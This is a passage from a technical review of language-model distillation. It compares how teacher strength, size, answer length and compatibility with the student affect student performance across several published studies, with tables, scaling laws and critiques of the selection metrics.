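| Gemma 2, 2B and 9B | 4 of 5 | +2.1 |
| Gemma 2, 9B and 27B | 1 of 5 | −1.0 |
| Phi-3, 7B and 14B | 0 of 5 | −1.5 |

Replacing a small teacher with a medium one nearly always helped, but using a still larger one usually didn't. Across the six families and five students, the largest teacher beat the smallest in 23 of 30 cases but was the best in its family in only 10. Five of the seven cases in which the smallest teacher won were in the Phi-3 family. In the other two, the smallest teacher was the instruction-tuned version of the student itself. Such a match didn't always help, since Qwen2-1.5B learned less from its own instruction-tuned version than from all but one of the other teachers.

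Some of the differences are small enough to be chance. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B's main score varied from 12.4 to 13.4 across training runs on four random samples of 80,000 instructions. Any two samples share most of their instructions, so the real variation is probably somewhat larger. Llama 3.1 405B was never more than 0.7 points behind the 70B model with these five students, which could easily be noise. Gemma-2-27b-it lost by 1.4 to 1.7 points with three of the students, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

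The team also tested a larger student, Llama-3.1-8B. Averaged in the same way, its scores were slightly higher with Gemma-2-27b-it as the teacher than with the 9B model (25.2 against 24.6), but two points lower with Llama 3.1 405B than with 70B. Qwen2.5-72B was again far ahead of Qwen2.5-7B (30.3 against 22.3).

Better answers from the same teacher still trained better students in one test. Gemma-2-9b-it wrote five answers to each instruction, and the reward model ArmoRM scored them. Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B reached 13.9 when trained on the highest-scoring answers and 12.0 when trained on the lowest-scoring ones. A second student reached 17.4 and 15.1, respectively.

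The quality of a teacher's answers also predicted its students' results fairly well. Xu and colleagues averaged the scores that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B gave to each teacher's answers. These averages had a Spearman correlation of 0.87 with the students' results, but the correlation was only 0.57 when ArmoRM scored the answers. The Skywork model generally gave higher scores to the larger models in a family, so its scores don't explain why medium-sized teachers often did best. The Phi-3 family was an exception to this scoring pattern, and its larger models may not have been stronger teachers.

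### Did the judges favor long answers?

Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4 came last because its answers were short. Students trained on short answers tend to write short answers, and automatic judges tend to prefer longer ones. Across the other 19 teachers, average answer length correlated with the students' results at 0.59, so length probably mattered.

It can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 was also last on the length-corrected score, at 6.63 against 9.52 for the next-lowest teacher. The results within families also hold on that score alone. Gemma-2-27b-it, Llama 3.1 405B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-32B each scored lower than the smaller teacher in the table above with four of the five students.

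The correction was not applied to Arena-Hard, which makes up half of the main score, and it does not remove other biases the judges may have, such as one toward headings and lists. A teacher that writes in the style the judge prefers will look like a good teacher even if the student learns only that style. Mathematics and coding avoid this problem because researchers can check the student's final answers.

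### Benchmark scores of reasoning teachers

Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?*, compared 11 reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, as teachers. Each teacher solved the same 5,000 math problems, and the team trained five pretrained student models on the full solutions. They repeated the whole procedure three times and averaged the results. Teachers and students took the same four math tests, so their scores in the table are directly comparable.

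| Teacher | Teacher's own score | Qwen3-14B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 92.3 | 77.2 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 58.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 91.2 | 71.8 | 22.0 | 45.0 | 53.4 | 26.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (671B) | 91.1 | 77.1 | 28.1 | 47.3 | 55.8 | 29.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 88.3 | 66.7 | 15.2 | 40.7 | 47.9 | 22.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 87.3 | 76.8 | 28.2 | 51.8 | 61.9 | 33.3 |
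| QwQ-32B | 85.2 | 77.4 | 27.1 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 33.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 83.4 | 69.5 | 17.9 | 42.7 | 48.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.5 | 74.6 | 26.5 | 52.0 | 61.2 | 34.2 |
| Nemotron-Super (49B) | 82.3 | 72.2 | 23.7 | 48.3 | 56.4 | 33.0 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus (14B) | 72.7 | 54.1 | 14.5 | 35.2 | 40.2 | 18.2 |
| Magistral-Small (24B) | 71.0 | 68.8 | 22.8 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 30.6 |

(The last five columns show the students' scores after training.)

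The Spearman correlation between the teachers' scores and the students' scores is 0.49 for Qwen3-14B, 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, 0.24 for Qwen3-4B and about zero for the two Qwen2.5 students. With 11 teachers, none of these is statistically significant. But all the teachers were far better at math than most of the students, so the table provides little evidence about teachers that can barely solve the problems themselves.

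The clearest results come from pairs of models from the same family. Qwen3-4B-Thinking trained better students than Qwen3-235B-Thinking in all five cases, by 5 to 8.5 points, although it is almost 60 times smaller and scored 4 points lower on the tests. GPT-OSS-20B also beat GPT-OSS-120B with every student. Magistral-Small, which scored lowest of the 11 models on the tests, trained better students than GPT-OSS-120B every time.

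Choosing the teacher with the highest benchmark score would still have worked reasonably well. That teacher, Qwen3-30B-Thinking, produced results within about 3 points of the best teacher's for every student, and within 0.2 points for Qwen3-14B. But results from Qwen3-235B-Thinking, which had the second-highest score, were 5.6 to 8.5 points behind the best. A high benchmark score therefore does not reliably identify a good teacher. Yang and colleagues also say that a weak teacher can be ineffective for a strong student. Their example is Qwen3-4B-Thinking teaching Qwen3-14B, but that student finished only 0.6 points behind the best result.

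Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) had already found in *OpenThoughts* that QwQ-32B could be a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1. They were building a public dataset of reasoning examples and tested each step of the process with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as the student. To choose a teacher, they had three models answer the same questions and trained the student on 31,600 examples from each. DeepSeek-R1 outperforms QwQ-32B on several of their benchmarks, by 9% on CodeElo (competitive programming), 8% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and 23% on JEEBench (engineering entrance exams).

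| Questions | Teacher | Student, code | Student, math | Student, science | Student, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | QwQ-32B | 29.5 | 58.7 | 44.6 | 44.2 |
| Code | DeepSeek-R1 | 27.2 | 54.7 | 46.5 | 42.3 |
| Code | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 0.5 | 52.1 | 37.2 | 29.0 |
| Math | QwQ-32B | 10.9 | 71.6 | 53.2 | 44.2 |
| Math | DeepSeek-R1 | 14.9 | 64.8 | 46.7 | 41.6 |
| Math | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 7.1 | 49.0 | 38.2 | 30.6 |

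The overall scores have standard errors of about half a point, so QwQ-32B's lead of roughly 2 to 2.5 points over DeepSeek-R1 is probably real. But when the training questions were about math, DeepSeek-R1's student was better at code, and when they were about code, its student was slightly better at science.

The two studies agree closely where they overlap. In both, QwQ-32B was a better teacher than DeepSeek-R1 for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student, and Phi-4-reasoning-plus was the worst teacher. But QwQ-32B's advantage didn't hold for every student model Yang and colleagues tested. The two teachers were practically equal with Qwen3-14B, and DeepSeek-R1 was slightly ahead with Llama-3.1-8B, the only student from outside the Qwen family.

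Mistakes in the labels don't seem to explain these results. When Guha and colleagues had a GPT model check the answers to math questions and remove those that failed, the student scored 40.0, compared with 41.6 when they removed the same number at random. *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher* (Hu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared only correct answers. Across 30 teachers, six students and six tasks, it found that the strongest teacher's correct answer to a question was not always the best one to learn from. Its method chooses among correct answers by estimating how hard each is for the student to learn, and it consistently improved the students.

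*Parameter-Efficient Retrievers for Polish and European Languages* (2026) reports an even stronger reversal in a small experiment with search models. It compared four teachers, all embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers so that a search engine can compare their meanings. The teachers scored 72.9, 72.3, 71.0 and 69.5 on a search benchmark, and their students scored 61.6, 62.5, 64.0 and 64.5 respectively, exactly the opposite order. With only four teachers, an exact reversal would happen by chance about once in 24 tries.

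### Do small students need small teachers?

*Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2025) argues that the answer depends on the student's size. The researchers fine-tuned ten students, already trained to follow instructions, on teachers' solutions to 7,500 problems from the MATH dataset. One comparison used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as teachers. Another used two teachers with 32 billion parameters each. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct wrote short solutions, and QwQ-32B-Preview wrote long ones with much more checking and reflection. The table shows the students' average scores on five math tests.

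| Student | 3B teacher | 72B teacher | 32B teacher, short solutions | 32B teacher, long solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.4 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 14.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 18.5 | 16.5 | 19.5 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 33.0 | 32.2 | 34.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 39.4 | 39.7 | 43.4 | 40.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.2 | 32.8 | 33.1 | 32.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.3 | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.1 | 25.6 | 31.5 | 35.2 |
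| Qwen2.5-14B | 49.9 | 52.9 | 54.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 53.0 | 59.5 | 59.3 | 73.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 53.3 | 57.6 | 54.3 | 58.2 |

Seven of the ten students scored higher with the 72B teacher than with the 3B teacher, and only the three smallest scored lower. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 0.8 points lower, little more than the effect of one question on AIME 2024, which has 30 questions and counts for a fifth of the average. The evidence that small students do better with a small teacher therefore comes mostly from the other two, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B.

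The table also weakens the case for small teachers, because the 32B teacher with short solutions beat the 3B teacher for nine of the ten students, including two of the three smallest. It also beat the 72B teacher for seven. As in the instruction study, a medium-sized teacher was often better than a much smaller or larger one.

Training on long solutions made a larger and more consistent difference. Compared with short solutions, they lowered scores by up to 7 points for all five students with 3 billion parameters or fewer and raised them by up to 14 points for all five larger students. The two teachers in this comparison were the same size, so the result reflects the kind of reasoning in the labels. The larger students' gains also show how much a strong reasoning teacher can help a student that is able to learn from it.

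Small students benefited from harder material when it made up a small share of their training data. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when a fifth of its examples had long solutions and the rest had short ones, compared with 40.3 for only long solutions and 43.4 for only short ones. Taking a fifth of the solutions from the 72B teacher and the rest from the 3B teacher gave 45.8, compared with less than 40 for either teacher alone. Li and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama-3.2-3B, though the gains were smaller. A developer who compares teachers only one at a time would miss these combinations.

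### More answers for the same money

A weaker model is usually cheaper to run, so the same budget buys more answers. Generating a token takes about $2P$ arithmetic operations for a model with $P$ parameters. If both models write solutions of the same length, then equal computing budgets allow

$$N_{\text{weak}} = \frac{P_{\text{strong}}}{P_{\text{weak}}}\, N_{\text{strong}}$$

solutions per problem. Bansal, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Smaller, Weaker, Yet Better*, applied this to Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B. For every solution from the 27B model, the 9B model wrote three. They kept only the solutions with correct final answers and used them to train three students.

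On the MATH dataset, students trained on the 9B model's solutions did better in every case than students trained on the 27B model's. With 30 solutions per problem from the 9B model and 10 from the 27B model, the relative gains were 5.8% for Gemma-7B, 2% for Gemma2-9B and 4.3% for Gemma2-27B. Gemma2-27B therefore did better with the smaller model's solutions than with its own. The 9B model's solutions covered 6% more problems and included 125% more distinct correct solutions per problem. Among solutions with correct final answers, however, the 9B model's reasoning was wrong more often, by 7 percentage points in the human check.

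When each model wrote only one solution per problem, the 27B model's data trained better students, so the weaker model's advantage came from quantity. This comparison still doesn't isolate the quality of individual labels, because the stronger model solves more problems, so more of its solutions pass the check.

The gains were larger with Google's Gemini 1.5 models, where the team spent the same amount on data from each model. At the time, Pro cost $10.50 per million output tokens and Flash cost $0.30, so one Pro solution cost as much as 35 Flash solutions. The three students did 11 to 32% better when trained on the Flash data than on the Pro data. Even five Flash solutions per problem, at a seventh of the price, improved results by 6 to 19%. Prices depend on business decisions as well as computing costs, so these figures might not hold for other models or later prices.

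Checking the answers also mattered. When the team kept all the solutions unchecked, more than 65% of those from both Gemma models had wrong final answers, and the 27B model's data became slightly better than the 9B model's. Flash's data was still better than Pro's, but two of the students learned more from five Flash solutions per problem than from 35, probably because the larger set contained more wrong ones.

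The case for using a small model's answers is weaker for today's reasoning models, because the compute calculation assumes that the small and large models write solutions of about equal length. A small model that generates ten times as many reasoning tokens as a large one may not save any compute.

### Stronger teachers in pretraining

Distillation can also start during pretraining, when the student is still learning to predict ordinary text. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, trained 24 teachers for this purpose, in four sizes from 0.7 to 8 billion parameters and with six amounts of text from 10 to 300 billion tokens. In the main experiment, the student had 1.7 billion parameters and learned from 50 billion tokens. It minimized

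$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$ is the KL divergence between the teacher's distribution over next tokens and the student's. Lu and Liu tried six values of the weight $\alpha$ with each teacher and reported the best, which makes this study less dependent on a single recipe than the others.

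The table shows how much each teacher reduced the student's perplexity compared with training on the same text without a teacher. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. The test texts came from 11 collections that differ from the training data.

| Teacher's training tokens | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | −3.2% | −1.1% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
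| 30 billion | −0.5% | 1.5% | 4.4% | 5.4% |
| 50 billion | 1.6% | 3.5% | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| 80 billion | 2.6% | 5.3% | 7.7% | 7.6% |
| 100 billion | 3.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 8.9% |
| 300 billion | 4.4% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 7.2% |

In most of the table, stronger teachers improved the student more. Among teachers trained on up to 100 billion tokens, larger ones gave larger improvements, with one trivial exception. The order reversed only at 300 billion tokens, where the 1.7B teacher gave a slightly larger improvement than the two larger ones. The 8B teacher was a better model after 300 billion tokens of training than after 100 billion, but the student's improvement fell from 8.9% to 7.2%.

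The 300-billion-token teachers showed a similar reversal on 15 benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. The student's accuracy rose by 4.3% with the 1.7B teacher and 2.8% with the 8B teacher. These are relative changes from a baseline of about 40%, so the gap is only about 0.6 percentage points. Two 3.8B models that Lu and Liu trained on 50 billion tokens with different random seeds differed by about as much, with accuracies of 42.2% and 42.9%. The perplexities of such pairs were much closer together, so the reversal in the table is more likely to be real.

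Weak teachers could also help if their labels had little weight in the student's training. A teacher of the same size as the student, trained on the same amount of text, reduced the student's perplexity by 3.5% and raised its benchmark accuracy by 1.5%. The 0.7B teacher trained on 30 billion tokens raised accuracy by 1.3% but made the student slightly worse at predicting text. All these comparisons hold the student's training text constant and leave out the compute used to train and run the teacher.

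A second experiment gave every teacher 50 billion tokens and varied the size of the student as well. Every student predicted held-out text from the training source best when taught by the 8B teacher. On the benchmarks, the two larger students also did best with the 8B teacher, but the two smaller ones did better with the 3.8B teacher.

### The opposite result in post-training

*Ministral 3* (2026), Mistral's report on its models with 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters, found that the best teacher changed from one stage of training to the next. During pretraining, the 14B model learned more from Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, than from the larger and much stronger Mistral Medium 3. The comparison didn't penalize the larger teacher for using more computing power, so that doesn't explain the result.

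Another weakness of the comparison is that the student was made from the smaller teacher. Mistral built the Ministral models by cutting parts out of Mistral Small 3.1 and retraining what was left, and it may be easier to train a student to imitate the model it came from. The result is good evidence about what worked for Mistral, but weaker evidence that 14B models in general should not be trained with a very strong teacher.

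In post-training, when the models learned to follow instructions, they benefited from the stronger teacher, Mistral Medium. Xu and colleagues often found the reverse at the same stage, so the stage alone doesn't determine whether a stronger teacher helps. The labels also differed. Mistral's students learned from the teacher's token probabilities, while Xu and colleagues' students saw only finished answers.

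Mistral also compared versions of the same teacher, which separates the effect of the teacher's training from that of its size. For pretraining the 3B model, an instruction-tuned teacher was better than one that had only been pretrained. The gains were large in mathematics and code but negligible in factual knowledge. For teaching models to follow instructions, a teacher that had also been trained on human preferences was always substantially better than one with only supervised fine-tuning. This advantage remained after the student's own preference training.

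A stronger teacher can also be made from the student itself. In *A Stronger Teacher Within*, Chen, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many subnetworks (experts) for each token. They made a copy of the model that used more experts per token, retrained it until the additional experts worked well together, and then improved it with reinforcement learning. The original model learned from this copy by on-policy distillation.

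The final models used no more experts per token than before, but their average scores in a subject area rose by up to 22.2 points. They scored up to 6.5 points higher than models that had received only reinforcement learning, and they often outscored their teachers. This stronger teacher was unusually easy for the student to follow because the two began with identical parameters and used the same tokens.

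## Why can a stronger model be a worse source of labels?

A stronger model can be a worse teacher for at least four reasons. Its probabilities can be overconfident, its training can erase useful signals that earlier versions gave, the student can be too limited to copy it, or its answers can be too unlike what the student already writes. Experiments support all four, but the cleanest ones used small models and students that learned from the teacher's probabilities. Among recent language models, in most cases where a stronger teacher produced a worse student, the student was trained on the teacher's written answers. Researchers can often predict which teacher will work in those cases, but they understand much less about why.

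### Overconfident probabilities

Menon, Rawat and colleagues (2021), in *A Statistical Perspective on Distillation*, start from the fact that an input often doesn't determine its label. A blurry photo might show a wolf or a husky, so each input $x$ has true class probabilities $p^*(y|x)$. A classifier $f$ should minimize its average loss under those probabilities,

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y p^*(y|x)\,\ell(y,f(x))\Big],$$

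where $\ell(y,f(x))$ is the loss if the label is $y$. Ordinary training data contain only one label per input, drawn from $p^*$. A perfect teacher would supply $p^*$ itself. Both kinds of label estimate $R(f)$ correctly on average, but Menon and colleagues prove that the perfect teacher's estimate never has a higher variance, and has a lower one unless the loss is the same for every possible label.

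Suppose an input has three possible classes with true probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, and the student currently predicts 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The student's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct class, so it is 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30, depending on which class is correct.

| Source of the label | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 | How often its top choice is correct | Estimate of the student's loss |
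|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probabilities | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 45% | 1.15 |
| One observed label | 1 for one class, 0 for the others | | | | 0.36, 1.61 or 2.30 |
| Teacher A | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 45% | 0.39 |
| Teacher B | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.15 | 40% | 1.20 |

Teacher A is more accurate than teacher B, but its labels are much worse. With teacher A's labels, the student's loss is 0.39 instead of 1.15, so most of the student's overconfidence doesn't show up in the loss, and training on these labels increases it. A single observed label can also be far off, but errors in observed labels average out over many examples, while teacher A's error doesn't because it is the same every time.

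Menon and colleagues' bound for imperfect teachers has one term for each kind of error. If $\tilde R(f)$ is the loss estimated from a teacher's probabilities $p_t$ on $N$ examples, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\tilde R(f)-R(f))^2\big] \;\leq\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{Var}\Big[\sum_y p_t(y|x)\,\ell(y,f(x))\Big] \;+\; c\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\big\|p_t(\cdot|x)-p^*(\cdot|x)\big\|_2\Big)^2,$$

where $c$ is a constant. More examples shrink the first term but not the second, which measures how far the teacher's probabilities are from the true ones. Accuracy doesn't appear in the bound. Since this is only an upper bound, it doesn't prove that poor probabilities always produce a poor student.

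A student that copied teacher A exactly on this input would still choose the most likely class. Its accuracy suffers only because it has to fit many inputs with one limited set of parameters, so exaggerated labels on some inputs can distort its predictions for others. In the best test of this, Menon and colleagues used artificial data with known probabilities. They built teachers that all made the same top choices, and so had the same accuracy, but they pushed some teachers' probabilities toward certainty or an even split. The students differed noticeably in accuracy, and the teacher with undistorted probabilities trained the most accurate student.

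They also trained image classifiers with 8 to 56 layers on CIFAR-100, which is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and used each to teach an 8-layer student. Deeper teachers were more accurate, but beyond 14 layers their probabilities became less accurate, and the 14-layer teacher trained the most accurate student. The difference in size between teacher and student could also explain this, although the general pattern held for students with 14 and 20 layers. They then softened a 32-layer teacher's probabilities by dividing its logits by a temperature. The probabilities were most accurate at a temperature of 2, and the student did best at 3. Developers can therefore use temperature to correct some of a teacher's overconfidence without replacing it.

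Language models face the same uncertainty at almost every token, because many continuations are usually reasonable. A student that learns from the teacher's written text sees only one sampled token at a time, so it loses the benefit of lower variance but still inherits the teacher's errors. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues trained students with 198 million parameters on either the teacher's full distribution or only its most likely token. Students trained on the full distribution were well calibrated, meaning that their probabilities matched how often tokens actually occurred. Those trained on the most likely token were overconfident, and longer training made this worse. A well-calibrated teacher can therefore provide overconfident labels if it always writes its most likely token. Xu and colleagues found that answers sampled more randomly trained better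 students, but the gain in one direct comparison was only 0.2 points.

Overconfidence can't explain every reversal. Loss on held-out text measures how good a model's probabilities are, and stronger pretrained models usually have lower loss. Between 100 and 300 billion tokens of training, the perplexity of Lu and Liu's 8-billion-parameter teacher fell from 8.1 to 6.8, and from 10.6 to 10.1 on texts unlike its training data. Its probabilities were better by both measures, but its student improved less.

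### Signals that disappear during training

A fully trained teacher can also give correct labels that are hard to learn from. *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum* (Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) studies this with a puzzle called sparse parity. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers, each +1 or −1. The label depends on the product of the numbers at $k$ fixed positions, which the learner isn't told. In the main experiment $d$ is 100 and $k$ is 6, so there are about 1.2 billion possible sets of positions.

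The puzzle is hard because identifying only some of the six relevant numbers doesn't help predict the label. No single one of them correlates with the label, and neither does the product of any five. A neural network therefore makes no visible progress for a long time and then suddenly solves the task. Wider networks tend to solve it sooner because they search many combinations in parallel.

The teacher was a network with 50,000 hidden units, and it made its sudden jump after about 10 million training steps. During the jump, its answers correlated much more with each of the six relevant numbers than with the other 94. If, for example, its answer agrees with a relevant number 55% of the time and with an irrelevant one 50% of the time, a student can detect the difference from a few hundred or thousand examples and identify the relevant positions one at a time. Once the teacher has mastered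 the puzzle, its answers equal the true labels and these correlations are gone.

In a test of this, each student had 100 hidden units and trained for a million steps on one intermediate version of the teacher, then on the final version. The intermediate versions came from the beginning, middle and end of the jump, at 9.7, 10.2 and 10.8 million steps. Only the student that started with the middle version reached 100% accuracy, although that version was less accurate than the final teacher. The labels were almost all-or-nothing, so the useful signal was in which answers the teacher chose across many inputs rather than in finely graded probabilities. Overconfidence can't explain the result, because every label in this puzzle is certain and the final teacher's probabilities are essentially perfect.

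Panigrahi and colleagues also prove an advantage for a simplified version of this training. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, a student that learns from one intermediate version and then the final one needs

$$2^k d^2\varepsilon^{-2} + k^3$$

examples to reach a loss of $\varepsilon$. The $k^3$ term is the cost of finding the relevant positions, and the rest is the cost of learning to combine them. Finding the positions from correct labels alone takes on the order of $d^{k-1}$ examples. With six relevant numbers out of 100, that is 10 billion, compared with 216 from the intermediate version (before constants). A final teacher that still has a small loss $\varepsilon$ may leave faint traces of the positions, but using them takes at least on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ examples, or a million if the loss is 0.001. The saving is therefore greatest when the final teacher is almost perfect.

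Panigrahi and colleagues found something similar in language when they trained BERT models, which fill in missing words, on sentences from an artificial grammar. The best intermediate teacher came from the middle of the period when the teacher's loss was falling fastest. It relied most on the words right next to the gap then, and learned to use longer contexts later. Students that learned from a series of intermediate versions improved faster than students that had only the final teacher or only the data. A student trained this way on Wikipedia and books also filled in words more accurately.

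These experiments help explain why stopping a teacher's training early can improve the student, as Cho and Hariharan found with image classifiers. They are less informative about comparisons between separate finished models, since a 4-billion-parameter model is not an early version of one with 235 billion. Each teacher also gave each input a single label rather than a written answer in the usual sense. A language model can write many different answers to the same question, and an early choice in an answer affects everything that follows.

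### When the student can't keep up

A small student may be unable to reproduce a strong teacher's probabilities even if they are excellent. Busbridge and colleagues measured this in 697 distillation runs, with models from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. The students learned only from the teachers' token probabilities. Their loss on real text, $L_S$, follows the law

$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\Big(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\Big)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

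$L_T$ is the teacher's loss, $N_S$ is the number of parameters in the student, and $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on. $\tilde L_S$ is the loss the same student would reach on the same amount of text without a teacher. The other letters are fitted constants. Everything after the plus sign is the student's shortfall compared with its teacher. As the teacher improves, $L_T$ falls but the shortfall grows, and beyond some point the shortfall grows faster than $L_T$ falls.

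The table applies the published constants to a student with 198 million parameters that trains on 128 billion tokens. Each teacher has trained on 20 tokens per parameter.

| Teacher | Teacher's loss | Student's shortfall | Student's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 2.48 |
| 0.5 billion parameters | 2.54 | 0.02 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion | 2.37 | 0.10 | 2.47 |
| 2 billion | 2.23 | 0.22 | 2.45 |
| 4 billion | 2.11 | 0.35 | 2.46 |
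| 8 billion | 2.00 | 0.47 | 2.47 |

For this student, a better teacher starts to hurt when the teacher's loss falls below about 2.2. For a student with 1.8 billion parameters and the same amount of text, the turning point is about 1.9, which is better than the 8-billion-parameter teacher. (The constant $d_1$, about 1.3, marks where the formula changes from one regime to another, not where the best teacher is.)

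Too strong a teacher does little damage here. Replacing the 2-billion-parameter teacher with the 8-billion-parameter one raises the student's loss by less than 0.02. That is within the law's prediction error of up to about 1%, but Busbridge and colleagues also saw stronger teachers produce worse students directly in their runs. Too weak a teacher does more damage, and with the smallest one in the table, the student does worse than with no teacher.

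In this law, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. Lu and Liu's results agree with this for text like the training data. Three of their teachers had 1.7, 3.8 and 8 billion parameters but almost the same perplexity on such text, between 10.0 and 10.3. They lowered the student's perplexity on it by 3.3%, 3.0% and 3.2%. But the smallest teacher clearly helped most on other kinds of text, so the teacher's loss doesn't capture everything that helps a student generalize.

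Busbridge and colleagues use a simple mathematical model to show how a better teacher can produce a worse student. The target is a list of numbers. The teacher can represent only the first $m$ of them and the student only the first $n$, and for each, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers can't exceed a limit. Suppose the target is 1, 1, 1, 1, the limit is 1.41 for both, and the student can represent two numbers. A teacher that can also represent two learns 1, 1, and the student copies it exactly, so both are at a distance of 1.41 from the target. A teacher that can represent all four learns 0.71 for each, because larger values would exceed the limit. Its distance from the target is only 0.59, but the student can copy only the first two numbers, so the student's distance rises to 1.47. The student does worse because the better teacher reduced the first two numbers to fit in two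 more that the student can't represent.

Real networks don't have exactly this limit, but Busbridge and colleagues found that students matched their teachers less closely as the teachers improved.

An earlier study, *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), proposes a simpler rule, that the best teacher is about 2.5 times the student's size. Its students were pruned versions of their teachers from the GPT-2 and Pythia families. The rule doesn't fit the table above, where the best teacher is about ten times the student's size. According to Busbridge and colleagues, a fixed relation between the two sizes is a special case of their law, for teachers trained on the ideal amount of text for their size.

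It is less clear how much capacity matters for written answers, which Busbridge and colleagues didn't test. *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026) looked for a pattern in students that learn from written reasoning. If capacity were the main problem, weaker teachers should be better for the smallest students, and this advantage should shrink or reverse for larger ones. The pattern appeared in some tasks but not others, and much stronger teachers trained better students despite it. In tasks such as logical deduction, where distillation barely worked, neither the teacher's strength nor the student's size reliably predicted the results. Li and colleagues found that small students learn mathematics better from short solutions, which fits the pattern well, so capacity probably matters in some kinds of reasoning.

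### Answers that suit the student

Xu and colleagues compare the mismatch to giving a college textbook to a primary school student. To find a suitable teacher without training on every candidate's answers, they designed the Compatibility-Adjusted Reward,

$$\mathrm{CAR} = \frac{r}{1+\beta L},$$

where $r$ is the average score that a reward model gives to the teacher's answers and $L$ is the student's average loss on them before training. A high loss means that the student would have been unlikely to write those answers itself. They set $\beta$, which controls how much this matters, to 3. Suppose one teacher's answers have an average score of 10 and a loss of 0.5, and another's have a score of 12 and a loss of 1. Their adjusted rewards are 4 and 3, so the teacher with the lower-scoring answers is the better choice.

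The table shows how well the adjusted reward predicted the ranking of 19 teachers, compared with the best of the three reward models alone.

| Student | Spearman correlation, reward alone | Spearman correlation, CAR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.875 | 0.884 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.884 | 0.900 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.746 | 0.811 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.909 | 0.905 |
| Llama-3.1-Minitron-4B | 0.939 | 0.944 |
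| Average | 0.871 | 0.889 |

The adjustment noticeably improved the prediction for only one student and made it slightly worse for another. The choice of reward model mattered much more, since ArmoRM's scores predicted the students' results far less well. Xu and colleagues also don't report testing the formula on teachers outside this group, so the small average gain could come partly from the choice of $\beta$. The results are weak evidence that compatibility explains results that answer quality doesn't.

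The formula's result also depends on the reward model's zero point, which is arbitrary. Subtracting 9 from every score would not change the reward model's preferences, but it would change the adjusted rewards in the example above from 4 and 3 to 0.4 and 0.75, reversing the choice. If the scores were negative, a higher loss would make a teacher look better.

Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *In Good GRACEs*, provide better evidence for compatibility. Their score, GRACE, needs no reward model and no check of whether the answers are correct. It uses the student's gradients, which show how each answer would change the student's parameters. The researchers divide a sample of the teacher's answers into $C$ groups and calculate

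$$\mathrm{GRACE} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\mathrm{Tr}\big(\hat\Sigma_{-i}^{-1}\,\Sigma_i\big).$$

The matrix $\Sigma_i$ describes the size and direction of the gradients in group $i$, and $\hat\Sigma_{-i}$ describes only the directions of those in all the other groups. Lower scores are better. Large gradients raise the score, especially if they point in directions that are rare in the other groups. A gradient in a direction that accounts for 1% of the other groups' gradients adds about 50 times as much as one of the same size in a direction that accounts for 50%. A low score therefore means that the answers require small changes to the student, and that different answers push it in similar directions or cover many directions evenly. The researchers also prove that the score limits how much the student's first training step can depend on any one question. Low dependence is a sign that the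 student is learning something general instead of memorizing.

The experiment used GSM8K to test 15 teachers, each at eight sampling temperatures. For a Llama student with 1 billion parameters, the table shows how strongly each measure was related to the student's accuracy after training, and how far the student fell behind the best student when trained by the teacher that the measure ranked highest.

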